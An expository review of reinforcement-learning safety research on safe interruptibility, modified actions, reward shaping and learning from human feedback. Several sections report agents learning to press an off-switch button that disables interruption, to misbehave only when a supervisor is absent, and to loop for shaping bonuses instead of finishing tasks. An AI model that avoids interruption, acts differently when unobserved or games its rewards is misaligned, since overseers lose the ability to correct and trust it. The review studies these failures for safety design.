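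Orseau and Armstrong model an interruption as a temporary change of policy. In state s, the operator wants to interrupt with probability I(s), and the agent obeys with probability θ. The probability that it takes action a is then

θI(s) × π_INT(a|s) + (1 − θI(s)) × π(a|s)

where π is the agent's own policy and π_INT is the one the operator imposes, such as "step back from the cliff". They call an agent *safely interruptible* if its own policy still converges to what would be best if no one ever interrupted it again. This has to hold for any choice of I and π_INT, with θ rising towards 1. The agent should learn neither to avoid interruptions nor to seek them.

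Their proof that some agents fail this test uses two states and a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9, or move to the second state and earn 1. In the second state it can earn 1 again, but the operator sometimes forces it to take an action that earns 0. Without interruptions, moving on is best and gives a return of 2. If the operator succeeds in forcing that action at least half the time, moving on gives a return of at most 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.75. Staying in the first state forever earns more, 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. An agent that includes the interruptions in its estimates therefore never goes where the operator can interrupt it.

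Interruptions affect the values that standard Sarsa learns. In the second state, the operator often makes the agent take a bad action, and Sarsa uses that action's low value to update its value for moving on. Q-learning uses the highest value in the second state instead, so it values moving on as if no one would interrupt. A modified version, Safe Sarsa, also learns values as if no one would interrupt, because it draws the next action for its update from the agent's own policy, even when the operator has made the agent do something else.

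Safe interruptibility is harder to achieve with several learners. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes control to brake, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Braking slows both cars, so Bob's car learns to follow too closely, and Adam can no longer brake when he needs to. Bob's car has learned this from interruptions to Adam's car, so giving each car its own safely interruptible algorithm would not help.

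El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that deleting certain experiences from the data solves the problem for agents that can detect interruptions and learn only about their own actions. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that simply removing the interrupted stretches from an agent's history is likely to introduce a new bias.

### What a permanent veto does to the guarantee

These results all require the environment to execute every action in every state infinitely often, which a good safety supervisor prevents. Orseau and Armstrong therefore don't allow an operator who always succeeds. In one schedule that satisfies their theorem, θ equals 1 − c/log t after t steps, with c between 0 and 1. With c at 1, the agent would still ignore about 7 percent of interruptions after a million steps, which may be tolerable for a robot in the rain but not for one at the edge of the lava.

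If the supervisor vetoes "right" from cell 33 every time, the environment never executes it and the learner never receives the −200. The theorem's guarantee then doesn't cover that entry. If the learner records only executed actions, the entry keeps its starting value, and if that value is high, the agent proposes "right" forever. More exploration would not help, since it only adds proposals for the supervisor to veto. The designer has to supply the missing information with a penalty, a low starting value, or a maximum that leaves out forbidden actions.

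### Modified actions

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends this theory to almost any kind of intervention. It adds one function, P(a | π, s), to the usual Markov decision process. This function gives the probability that the environment executes action a in state s when the agent's policy is π. The resulting model, called a *modified-action Markov decision process*, covers vetoes, interruptions, and accidental changes such as a damaged motor. Because the function depends on the whole policy, the model also covers a supervisor who tests the agent in one situation before deciding what to allow in another.

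Langlois and Everitt prove that Q-learning converges to the best policy for the unmodified environment, again provided that every action is executed infinitely often. Once the environment has executed an action, the reward and the next state don't depend on who chose it, and the rest of the update uses only the agent's own table. The equations that the final values must satisfy therefore don't include the modification.

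For Sarsa, the result depends on which next action is used in the update. *Virtual Sarsa*, like Safe Sarsa, draws it from the agent's own policy, and it converges to the same values as Q-learning. *Empirical Sarsa* uses the action the environment executes, so it accounts for interventions at later steps but not at the current one. The agent therefore avoids supervised states, but if it enters one, it proposes the same actions it would without supervision.

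Empirical Sarsa may also never settle. Langlois and Everitt construct a case in which the supervisor replaces an action only if the agent is certain to choose it. While the agent is still uncertain, that action looks worth at least 2.8, against 2 for the best alternative, so the agent becomes more likely to choose it. Once the agent is certain to choose it, the supervisor starts replacing the action and its value drops to −0.8.

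They tested the algorithms in three small environments. In the first, the agent chooses between doing a task in a simulation and doing it in reality, and the environment reverses the choice 10 percent of the time. The reward function has a flaw that lets the agent earn one point more by exploiting it than by completing the task:

| | Complete the task | Exploit the flaw | Abort |
|---|---|---|---|
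| Simulation | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 | −3 |

When the agent is in reality, a supervisor first checks what its policy would do in the simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor forces the agent to abort. Langlois and Everitt ran each algorithm 100 times for ten million steps, and a given algorithm reached the same policy every time.

Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa chose reality and tried to exploit the flaw everywhere, so the supervisor kept stopping them. Under the environment's rules, this policy earns an average of −2.6 per episode, while choosing reality and completing the task would earn 1.8. Both algorithms started with the better policy because of their tie-breaking order, then learned the worse one. Empirical Sarsa chose the simulation, where no one intervenes, and exploited the flaw there, earning an average of 0.6.

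Methods that optimise total return directly can adapt to the supervisor's presence. Langlois and Everitt tested one such method, and it did adapt. They argue that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be the best of the agents they tested, despite low scores, because these two attempt the exploit openly and so reveal the flaw in the reward function.

### The off switch and the whisky

Langlois and Everitt took their other two environments from *AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017). In the off-switch grid, the agent has to pass through a corridor to reach a goal. It receives a reward of 50 for reaching the goal and loses 1 for each step. One cell in the corridor has a 50% chance of holding the agent there until the episode ends. A button off the direct route disables this mechanism. The agent gets the most reward by pressing the button, but the designers want it to leave the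 button alone.

In the whisky grid, the goal is again worth 50, and a flask of whisky on the way is worth 5. After drinking the whisky, the agent moves at random 90 percent of the time and has trouble reaching the goal. Here the designers want the agent to take this effect into account and walk around the flask.

| | Presses the button | Drinks the whisky |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | no | yes |
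| Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa | yes | no |

Langlois and Everitt used simplified versions of both grids. Every final policy of a given algorithm behaved the same way, although some runs of Virtual Sarsa switched back and forth on the off-switch grid during training. (Their paper gives the number of runs as 10 in one place and 15 in another.) No algorithm got both grids right, because each either allows for changes to its actions or ignores them. The Q-learning agent drinks the whisky because its value estimates are based on collecting the reward of 5 and then walking straight to the goal.

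Leike and colleagues had suspected that the difference was between off-policy and on-policy learning. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample because it is on-policy but behaves like Q-learning.

Their own experiments used larger agents with neural networks, trained for a million steps. An actor-critic agent learned to press the button. Rainbow, a more complex algorithm based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after the researchers changed what it recorded. When the agent proposed "left" in the corridor, the mechanism made it execute "up", into a wall. Rainbow had to store "up", the action it executed. If it stored "left", it would learn that going left from this cell leads nowhere, and it would treat the interruption as an obstacle it could remove by pressing the button.

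The same choice could solve the problem in the whisky grid. Langlois and Everitt point out that Q-learning would avoid the flask if it recorded its proposed moves instead of the random ones it executed. Designers can therefore choose for each kind of intervention, storing the executed action if the agent should ignore the intervention and the proposed action if the agent should account for it. This works only if the intervention depends on what the policy would do in the current state, so it fails when a supervisor bases the decision on the agent's behaviour in other states.

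### When the agent can see the supervisor

Even a large enough penalty can fail if the agent can tell whether anyone is there to impose it. Leike and colleagues tested this with the absent-supervisor grid, where a short route to the goal crosses a penalty cell. The agent loses 30 points for crossing that cell when the supervisor is present and nothing when the supervisor is away. The supervisor is present in half the episodes, chosen at random, and the agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The designers want the agent to take the long route every time, but both the actor-critic agent and Rainbow learned to take the short route whenever the supervisor was away.

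With a table of values, the update rule should produce this result, because "cell 33 with the supervisor present" and "cell 33 with the supervisor absent" are different states, and a penalty in one never changes the entries of the other. Leike and colleagues suggest random inspections that the agent can't predict, so that it always has reason to behave as if someone were watching. For a person who vetoes actions, this means the agent's observations must not show whether anyone is supervising.

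## Changing the reward without changing the task

A supervisor who blocks nothing can still steer the agent through its rewards. Engineers do this routinely, because the reward that defines a task is often too rare to learn from. The reward for a simulated walking robot, for example, is usually its forward movement minus a small penalty for effort, plus a fixed bonus for every time step it stays upright. (Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, removed that bonus from their test tasks because the bonus already built a safety rule into the reward.) The engineer trains an agent, watches what it does, changes a weight or adds a term, and trains again. A person can also give the agent extra rewards as it acts. Either way, each addition gives the agent something else to maximise, and the agent may collect more reward from that than from the task.

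Suppose an agent in state A can go to the goal, which pays 5 and ends the episode, or go to state B and come back. The engineer thinks B is a useful place to pass through and adds +1 for each entry to it. With γ = 0.9, going back and forth forever earns

1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

This beats going straight to the goal. A single lap followed by the goal earns 1 + 0.81 × 5 = 5.05, which also beats 5. The agent faces the same choice after each lap, so it always prefers another. If the reward for the goal were 6, the same bonus would do no harm. The engineer can't tell which case applies from the bonus alone.

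In the best-known case, from *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) rewarded their agent for driving towards a goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point.

### Charging for the way back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of bonus that can't create such a loop. The designer gives every state s a number φ(s), its potential, which is higher for more promising states. On each step from s to s′, the agent receives its usual reward plus

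F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

The agent gains by moving to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over n steps, starting from s₀, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … = γⁿφ(sₙ) − φ(s₀)

Every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus, multiplied by the same power of γ, so it cancels. In a task that never ends, the term γⁿφ(sₙ) shrinks to zero as long as the potentials are bounded. In a task with episodes, the designer has to set the potential to zero wherever an episode ends. That leaves only −φ(s₀), which the agent cannot change. The return of every policy from a given start therefore shifts by the same amount, so the best policy stays the best. Klassen (2016) points out in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal too.

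In the loop, let φ(B) be 10/9 and let the other potentials be zero. Entering B still gives a reward of 0.9 × 10/9 = 1. Leaving B now gives a reward of −10/9, which is discounted to 0.9 × −10/9 = −1 because it comes one step later. A lap therefore gives a total reward of zero, and reaching the goal still gives 5.

The shaping reward over a lap isn't always zero. With φ(A) = 2 and φ(B) = 3, entering B gives 0.7 and leaving it gives −1.2, so a lap totals −0.38 after discounting, and circling forever totals −2. Reaching the goal now gives 5 − 2 = 3, so it still beats circling by 5. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, a review of the theory, warns against the common statement that potential-based shaping gives zero reward around a loop. The proof guarantees that looping can't earn more shaping reward than any other behaviour.

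Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any other change to the rewards, apart from rescaling them all, can change which policy is best in some environment. A designer who wants to use another kind of bonus safely therefore has to know something about the environment.

### Where episodes end

The condition on final states is easy to overlook. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example in which an agent chooses between two goals, one with a reward of 0 and the other with a reward of 100. The designer has given the worthless goal a potential of 1,000 and the good one a potential of 10, and the agent starts in a state with potential zero. With γ = 0.9, the worthless goal now yields 900 and the good one 100 + 9 = 109. If both goals have a potential of zero, the agent compares the original rewards of 0 and 100.

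Grześ had earlier suggested giving no shaping reward on the last step, but this only moves the problem to the states just before the goals. The potential also has to be zero when a run stops for another reason, such as a time limit. The state where that run stopped can keep its ordinary potential in runs that continue through it.

### Potentials as starting values

The proof allows any potential, including useless ones. Klassen notes that the ideal choice is the value of each state under the best policy. On the lava grid, where the best route runs from 34 through 33 to the goal, this gives φ(34) = 0.9 and φ(33) = 1:

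| Move | Reward | Shaping reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 34, down to 33 | 0 | 0.9 × 1 − 0.9 = 0 | 0 |
| 33, down to the goal | +1 | 0 − 1 = −1 | 0 |
| 33, back up to 34 | 0 | 0.9 × 0.9 − 1 = −0.19 | −0.19 |
| 33, right into lava | −200 | 0 − 1 = −1 | −201 |

Every move on the best route earns zero and every mistake brings an immediate penalty, so the agent needn't wait for values to spread back from the goal. A designer who already knew these values would not need to train the agent. Ng and colleagues used a rough estimate in a grid where each step earned a reward of −1 and moves went as intended about 80 percent of the time. Their potential was minus the distance to the goal, divided by 0.8.

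The −201 arrives only after the agent has stepped into the lava, however, and the potential gives it no warning beforehand. Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, shows why. Take one Q-learner with shaping and a table of zeros, and another without shaping whose entries all start at φ(s). The correction that each makes after a step is

r + γφ(s′) − φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

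where Q is the first learner's table. In the first learner, the potentials come from the shaping reward. In the second, they come from its starting values. The two tables therefore always differ by φ(s), which is the same for every action in a state. Since ε-greedy and softmax agents depend only on the differences between actions, both learners behave identically. On the lava grid, shaping with φ(33) = 1 amounts to starting all four entries for cell 33 at 1, including the one for walking into the lava.

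High potentials, like optimistic starting values, can therefore lead a learner that stores only executed actions to keep proposing an action the teacher has vetoed.

If the potentials are too low, the learner's value estimates start below the true values, and Wiewiora points out that it may then need time exponential in the size of the task just to find the goal once. For a learner that stores its values in a table, he recommends setting the starting values directly and leaving the rewards unchanged.

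With neural networks the equivalence is no longer exact, and details that are irrelevant in theory can affect learning. For example, adding a constant to every potential changes all returns equally, but Bahrpeyma reports that Müller and Kudenko (2025) improved learning this way in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*. Shaping also doesn't always speed up learning much. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* compared potential-based shaping with ordinary bonuses on a humanoid robot and found that it made learning only slightly faster. But it tolerated changes of scale much better, which helps engineers who set the weights by trial and error.

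### Changing the potential during training

A teacher who sees the agent struggling may want to revise the potentials. *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (Devlin and Kudenko, 2012) proved that this is safe if the formula uses each state's potential at the moment the agent arrived there, because the terms then cancel as before. In the loop, suppose the teacher raises φ(B) to 10/9 before each visit and lowers it to zero while the agent is there. If the formula used the lowered value when the agent left, it would subtract nothing for leaving, and every lap would again add 1 to the agent's reward.

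Large agents make this harder because they store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. According to Bahrpeyma, the potentials no longer cancel if a stored step uses the updated potential for the arrival state but the old one for the departure state. Recomputing both with the current potential keeps the best policy unchanged for that potential, but the learner then faces a slightly different problem after every revision.

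Devlin and Kudenko also showed that no set of starting values can reproduce the effect of a changing potential, because starting values are fixed before training, while changes to the potential can influence exploration throughout it.

### Advice about actions

People often find it easier to recommend actions than to rate states. In *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015) used a 20 × 20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner, where the obvious advice is to move right or down. When they gave the agent a plain bonus for following this advice, it got worse over training because it found a loop and stopped pursuing the goal.

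Their remedy was to convert the advice into a potential automatically. While the agent learns its task, it also learns a second value function φ(s, a), using the advice bonus with its sign reversed as the reward. Once φ has settled,

φ(s, a) = −bonus + γφ(s′, a′)

on average, and so the shaping reward γφ(s′, a′) − φ(s, a) equals the bonus. The agent learned faster than one without advice. Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the method also preserved the best policy, provided φ started at zero.

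That can't be right in general, because if the shaping reward ends up equal to the original bonus, the agent eventually has the same incentive as before. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, including Harutyunyan, found the error in the proof (*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, 2020). The shaped values differ from the true ones by the current φ(s, a), not its starting value. Because φ depends on the action as well as the state, this difference can change which action looks best. They confirmed this on a 2 × 2 grid, where an agent given advice that led away from the goal never learned the best route, even with more exploration.

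Adding the current φ(s, a) back before choosing an action restores the guarantee, but good advice then slowed the agent down. Positive advice makes φ more and more negative, so adding it back penalizes the actions the teacher recommended.

Behboudian and colleagues then stopped changing the reward. In their method, *policy invariant explicit shaping*, the agent learns Q from the environment's reward alone and φ from the advice, and picks the action with the highest

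Q(s, a) − ξφ(s, a)

The weight ξ starts at 1 and falls by 1/C after each episode until it reaches zero. With this decay, good advice sped up learning and bad advice did no lasting harm. But C was chosen to suit the quality of the advice. On the small grid, bad advice had influence for 5 episodes and good advice for 50. A teacher who doesn't know how good the advice is would have to guess C. The method is also unsuitable for enforcing a safety rule, because a warning has no influence once ξ reaches zero.

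Recent work has looked for ways to keep bonuses that aren't derived from a potential. Bahrpeyma describes a 2024 method by Forbes and colleagues that subtracts every bonus in full by the end of the episode, but restricts how bonuses may depend on the agent's actions. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes and colleagues, 2025) removes that restriction. It uses the learner's value estimates to adjust the bonus so that actions that are worse for the task still look worse to the learner. Bahrpeyma reports that this preserved the benefit of curiosity bonuses in Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that requires a lot of exploration, whereas earlier corrections had lost it.

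Engineers can now generate reward programs with language models. Bahrpeyma notes that such a program normally replaces the task's reward instead of adding to it, so the guarantee doesn't apply, and any mistake in the code becomes part of the agent's objective. An engineer could instead have the model generate a potential, then compute F from it. A poor potential might slow learning but would not change the best policy.

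### What shaping cannot forbid

The guarantee also applies to dangerous policies. If the original reward makes a dangerous policy the best one, potential-based shaping keeps it the best by exactly the same margin. In the off-switch grid of Leike and colleagues, for example, the agent gets the most reward by pressing the button that disables the interruptions. If a designer gave every state after the button press a potential of −100, the agent would lose about 100 on pressing the button but, allowing for discounting, get all of it back by the end of the episode. To stop the agent pressing the button, the designer has to impose a penalty that the agent never gets back, which changes the task.

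A tiny penalty is enough when the supervisor replaces the forbidden action, but if nobody blocks the action, the penalty must exceed everything the agent could gain by causing the accident.

Suppose each step pays between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, so that no policy can earn more than 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. After its last chance to avoid an accident, the agent may go on collecting 1 per step for n steps before the accident happens. In the worst case, the safe alternative pays nothing at all. If the accident ends the episode, a single penalty P deters the agent when

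0.99ⁿ × P > (1 − 0.99ⁿ) / 0.01

If the agent can carry on earning afterwards, the right side becomes the full 100. The smallest sufficient penalties in this worst case are:

| Steps from the last chance to the accident | Accident ends the episode | Agent carries on earning |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10.6 | 110.6 |
| 100 | 173 | 273 |
| 500 | 15,100 | 15,200 |

When an accident results from a much earlier action, its penalty must be very large, because discounting shrinks distant penalties to almost nothing. A penalty of 100 that comes 500 steps later counts for only 0.66.

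Thomas and colleagues derived the rule for the case in which the accident ends everything. In their version, the agent stays in the unsafe state and loses C on every step forever, which equals a single penalty of C/(1 − γ). With rewards between r_min and r_max, and an accident at most H steps after it becomes unavoidable, they require

C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max

This assumes that the environment has no randomness. Otherwise the agent may accept a small risk for a small gain, and the smaller the risk, the larger the penalty needed to deter it. Suppose each step carries a penalty of 0.1, and a path beside the lava saves four steps but raises the chance of falling in by one in a thousand. The agent will take the longer path only if the lava penalty exceeds about 0.4/0.001 = 400, so the −200 of the lava grid would be too mild.

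*ROSARL* (Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues, 2023) gives a general bound on the penalty for tasks without discounting in which an accident ends the episode. The bound is the gap between the highest and lowest reward, multiplied by the longest expected time to the end of an episode and divided by the smallest nonzero difference that the choice of policy can make to the chance of ending safely. With rewards from −0.1 to 1, episodes of up to 50 steps and a smallest difference of 0.001, any penalty above 1.1 × 50/0.001 = 55,000 is enough.

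They also state that any milder penalty makes the best policy unsafe, which is false. In an environment where nothing is random, each step has a reward of −0.1, and a goal two steps away has a reward of 1, the best policy avoids the lava even without a penalty for falling in, because the agent would miss the goal.

Designers can't just set a huge penalty, because large penalties slow learning. Nangue Tasse and colleagues measured this on a lava grid where a random move replaced the agent's choice a quarter of the time. Small penalties left the final policy unsafe, and large ones made the agent take longer to settle on a policy. They therefore let the agent set its own penalty, equal to the gap between the highest and lowest values it had seen so far. In a simulated task where a robot had to reach a goal among obstacles, this led to far fewer collisions than three standard methods, two of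 which put an explicit limit on accidents. The robot earned less reward, partly because it took longer routes.

Even a penalty of the right size comes too late to prevent a model-free agent's first accident, as happened with the Atari agent that Saunders and colleagues penalized but did not block. Thomas and colleagues' agent learned a model of its environment, used it to imagine up to ten steps ahead, and received the penalty for imagined accidents as well as real ones. On four simulated robots, it had far fewer accidents than several model-free methods designed for safety and performed about as well. But it first took random actions to collect data for its model, and nothing prevented accidents during that stage.

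## How people reward and correct a learning agent

The results on shaping assume that the extra rewards follow a rule. A person rewarding an agent while watching it follows no such rule, and may intend a reward to convey something the learning algorithm cannot use. Since the mid-2000s, researchers have asked ordinary people to teach learning agents and recorded how they do it.

### Sophie's Kitchen

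Thomaz and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, questioned the assumption that people reward a learner only for what it has just done, and tested it with a computer game, Sophie's Kitchen. In the game, a simulated robot named Sophie has to bake a cake. The robot must put flour and eggs into a bowl, stir them with a spoon, pour the batter into a tray and put the tray in the oven. It receives a penalty of 0.04 for each step. Some mistakes, such as putting the eggs in the oven, bring a penalty of 1 and send the robot back to the start.

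In the first study, which Thomaz and Breazeal describe in *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, 18 people trained the robot for as long as they liked. They earned between $5 and $10, depending on how much of the cake the robot then baked alone. The robot learned by standard Q-learning (α = 0.3, γ = 0.75). Players could use the mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any time. They could also click on an object to attach a reward to it, but the algorithm ignored the object and treated this as an ordinary reward. Players were told that rewards were feedback and that they could not tell the robot what to do.

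Many players tried to use rewards to guide the robot's next action. For example, 15 of the 18 players rewarded an empty bowl or tray on the shelf at least once. Baking the cake never involves putting either one back there, so such a reward can only mean "use this next". Q-learning, however, credits the reward to the previous action. If the robot has just put down the spoon and the player rewards the bowl, the robot learns that putting down the spoon was a good idea.

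Most players also gave more positive rewards than negative ones, even in the first quarter of training, when the robot was still getting most things wrong. Thomaz and Breazeal suggest that players may have wanted to encourage the robot, or may have given up on negative rewards because these had no visible effect. A Q-learner that receives a negative reward acts differently only when it returns to the same state, which can take a long time.

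In Thomaz and Breazeal's study, players gave an average of 0.77 rewards per action, and the rate rose over the first three quarters of training. Thomaz and Breazeal had expected it to fall, as an earlier study had found. In interviews, many players said they gave more rewards once they decided that their rewards were helping. Many also tried the object rewards and then stopped, and several said, correctly, that these did not seem to be working.

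### A separate channel for guidance

Thomaz and Breazeal then gave players a second kind of message. Before each action the robot paused for 1.5 seconds, and the player could click on an object to direct its attention there. The algorithm then chose at random among the actions involving that object. Thomaz (2006), in a doctoral thesis also called *Socially Guided Machine Learning*, compared training with and without this guidance. Thomaz, as the expert, trained ten robots each way on a shortened version of the task, and two groups of ordinary players trained on the game itself. Guidance reduced every measure:

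| Reduction with guidance | Expert | Ordinary players |
|---|---|---|
| Trials needed to learn the task | 30% | 48.8% |
| Actions needed | 39% | 54.9% |
| Failed trials | 48% | 37.5% |
| Failed trials before the first success | 45% | 41.2% |
| Different states visited | 40% | 49.6% |

Players without guidance saw an average of 18.9 failed trials, and players with guidance still saw about 12. Guidance narrows the robot's choice of actions, but players cannot use it to stop an action the robot is about to take.

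Players also guided better when they could see which actions the algorithm was choosing between. In one version, the robot first looked at the objects involved in its highest-rated actions. Players then gave more guidance when there were many such actions than when there were few.

### When praise is worth more than the goal

W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone took another approach in 2009 with TAMER, which learns to predict the teacher's feedback. As MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) explain in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, TAMER matches each piece of feedback to what the agent did 0.2 to 0.8 seconds earlier, to allow for the teacher's reaction time. If the agent made several decisions in that interval, TAMER divides the feedback among them. From these examples it learns a function that predicts the feedback for any action in any state, and the agent takes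 the action with the highest prediction. The agent doesn't consider feedback it might receive later, which amounts to setting the discount factor γ to zero.

The reason for looking no further ahead is that people are generous. Suppose a teacher on the lava grid gives 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0.25 for every harmless move. From cell 33, going straight to the goal earns 1. With γ = 0.9, stepping away and back first earns

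0.25 + 0.9 × 0.25 + 0.81 × 1 = 1.285

and wandering forever earns 0.25/(1 − 0.9) = 2.5. The agent therefore does best by never finishing. The goal is worth taking at once only if γ is below 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and a teacher who gave 0.5 per harmless move would need γ below 0.5. Knox and Stone, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call this the problem of "positive circuits" and trace it to people's bias towards positive reward. Potential-based shaping would avoid it, but only if the teacher subtracted the right amount at every step.

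A stern teacher can cause a worse problem. If the agent receives −0.25 at every step, continuing forever gives a return of −2.5 at the same γ, so an agent that cannot find the goal does better by ending the episode with an accident that carries a penalty of only 1.

With a generous teacher, the agent loops because reaching the goal ends its rewards. Knox and Stone (2014) made simple episodic tasks continuing, so that training carries on after the agent reaches the goal. On the lava grid, an agent sent back to 34 each time would earn 0.25, 1, 0.25, 1 and so on by taking the direct route, and only 0.25 per step by wandering. The direct route is therefore better at any discount factor above zero. The change reduced the problem and in some cases removed it. It also let their new algorithm, VI-TAMER, become the first to learn from human rewards while taking future ones into account.

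VI-TAMER updates its estimate for every state in each sweep, which is impractical in a large environment. *Framing reinforcement learning from human reward* also tested updating the states near the agent more often than the rest. With this change, people's tendency to give more positive than negative reward caused problems even in continuing tasks.

### Praise for getting better

TAMER assumes that a teacher would give the same action in the same state the same feedback throughout training. MacGlashan and colleagues tested this by asking people online to train a virtual dog. The dog had to reach a yellow cell as fast as possible without crossing green ones. The instructions said that it was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and the dog behaved accordingly in the first two episodes. In the third, every dog took the "alright" route, which avoids the green cells but is longer than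 necessary. People rated each step on a scale from −50, at the end for punishments such as scolding or a mild electric shock, to 50, at the end for praise and treats. These are their ratings of the first step of the third episode, which was the same for everyone:

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 |

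People tended to reward the step if it followed bad behaviour and to punish it otherwise. The instructions told them what to expect, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly a teacher would form such expectations on their own.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that this kind of feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage,

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

where Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and then following the agent's current policy, and V(s) is the return from following that policy throughout. Suppose three actions in a state are worth 1, 5 and 10. While the agent nearly always takes the worst one, the middle one has an advantage of about +4. Once it nearly always takes the best one, the middle one has an advantage of about −5, and the best one has an advantage of about zero. A teacher who gives feedback this way praises each improvement, later punishes the same action when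 the agent can do better, and says less and less as the agent learns.

Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), is an actor-critic method without the critic. The critic's temporal-difference error is an estimate of the advantage, so the teacher's feedback f can take its place. After each action, the algorithm changes the policy's parameters θ by

Δθ = α f ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a)

where ∇π(s, a) is the direction in parameter space that makes the action more likely. Positive feedback therefore makes the action more likely, negative feedback makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. If the feedback equals the advantage on average, the policy converges to a local optimum, meaning one that no small change would improve. No teacher can guarantee that, because the agent's policy is hidden and the teacher has to guess it from the agent's behaviour.

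MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER on a small wheeled robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds. The trainer used a game controller to give +1, +4 or −1. With COACH the robot learned five behaviours, such as following a pink ball, in under two minutes each. With TAMER it learned the three simplest but failed at the two that combined several skills. In one, the robot had to alternate between the ball and a cylinder, but after training with the cylinder it had forgotten some of what it had learned about the ball. In the other, the trainer used the ball to lure the robot to the cylinder and then rewarded the whole approach, but TAMER can't apply a reward to such a long series of actions.

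In one test, the trainer taught the robot to stay still near the ball with a rapid burst of rewards, and then to drive forward when it saw only the cylinder. With both objects present, the robot correctly stayed still, but after the trainer gave it a single reward, it drove forward. TAMER had predicted a large reward for staying because of the earlier burst, and the single reward pulled this prediction below the one for driving forward. This can't happen with COACH, because any reward for staying strengthens that behavior. But the trainer was one of the researchers and deliberately gave the kind of feedback that COACH is designed for, so the trials don't show how well other people could train a robot with it.

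Relative feedback, which judges an agent against its past behavior, causes a problem for safety because a catastrophic action is unacceptable whatever the agent did before. If an agent used to walk into lava and now walks along its edge, a teacher who rewards improvement will praise it. That praise is useful only if the teacher stays long enough to punish the same behavior later.

### Correcting the action before it happens

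In *Supervised Autonomy for Online Learning in Human-Robot Interaction* (2017), Senft, Baxter and colleagues rebuilt Sophie's Kitchen and had 40 people teach the same learner in two ways. One way used rewards and guidance much as Thomaz and Breazeal had designed them, and the robot tried to undo its last action after a negative reward.

In the other, called SPARC, the robot looks at the object or place involved in the action it is about to take and waits two seconds. The teacher can click on something else to make the robot take a different action, but never gives a reward directly. If the teacher does nothing, the robot carries out its proposal and the program adds a reward of 0.25. If the teacher corrects the robot, the program gives 0.5 to the action the teacher chose and nothing to the one it replaced.

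Everyone used both methods, three sessions with each, and half the people started with each method. A session could last up to 25 minutes, and the robot then had to bake the cake alone. Most participants knew little about machine learning. The table gives the median teaching time in each session, and the average workload that people reported afterwards on a standard questionnaire covering mental effort, time pressure, frustration and similar demands:

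| Method | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 | Workload |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards, used first | 16.3 min | 7.4 min | 6.2 min | 12.9 |
| Corrections, used first | 9.0 min | 3.6 min | 2.5 min | 8.95 |
| Rewards, used second | 9.4 min | 5.2 min | 3.0 min | 13.9 |
| Corrections, used second | 4.0 min | 2.5 min | 1.5 min | 7.44 |

Only five of the 40 people ever got the robot to bake the whole cake by rewarding it. With corrections, the robot baked it after 79 of the 120 sessions. People who corrected the robot also saw fewer failures during training in every comparison. They gave fewer inputs overall, though the difference was significant in only two of the six sessions. Thirty-eight of the 40 preferred the robot they could correct, and half of all participants explained their choice in terms of control. Ten found teaching by reward more natural, for reasons such as people learning from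 their mistakes.

One of the researchers also taught the robot five times with rewards and five times with corrections, following the best possible strategy for each. The robot learned the task every time. On average, teaching with rewards took 4.5 minutes and led to 3.2 failures, while teaching with corrections took 36 seconds and led to none. Even an expert who rewards perfectly can't prevent failures, because the reward comes after the action.

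Among ordinary participants, the median number of failures in the last session with corrections was zero, and the median robot completed the task. Senft and colleagues infer that more than half of the participants taught the whole task without failure. The medians alone don't establish this, because some participants who avoided failures may have had robots that didn't complete the task.

### What a correction gains

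A correction gives the robot the right action, while a reward of −1 shows only that one action was poor and leaves the robot to search among the others. Senft and colleagues also attribute the poor results with rewards to people not consistently rewarding correct actions. With SPARC, people don't have to remember to reward correct actions, because the system treats their silence as approval.

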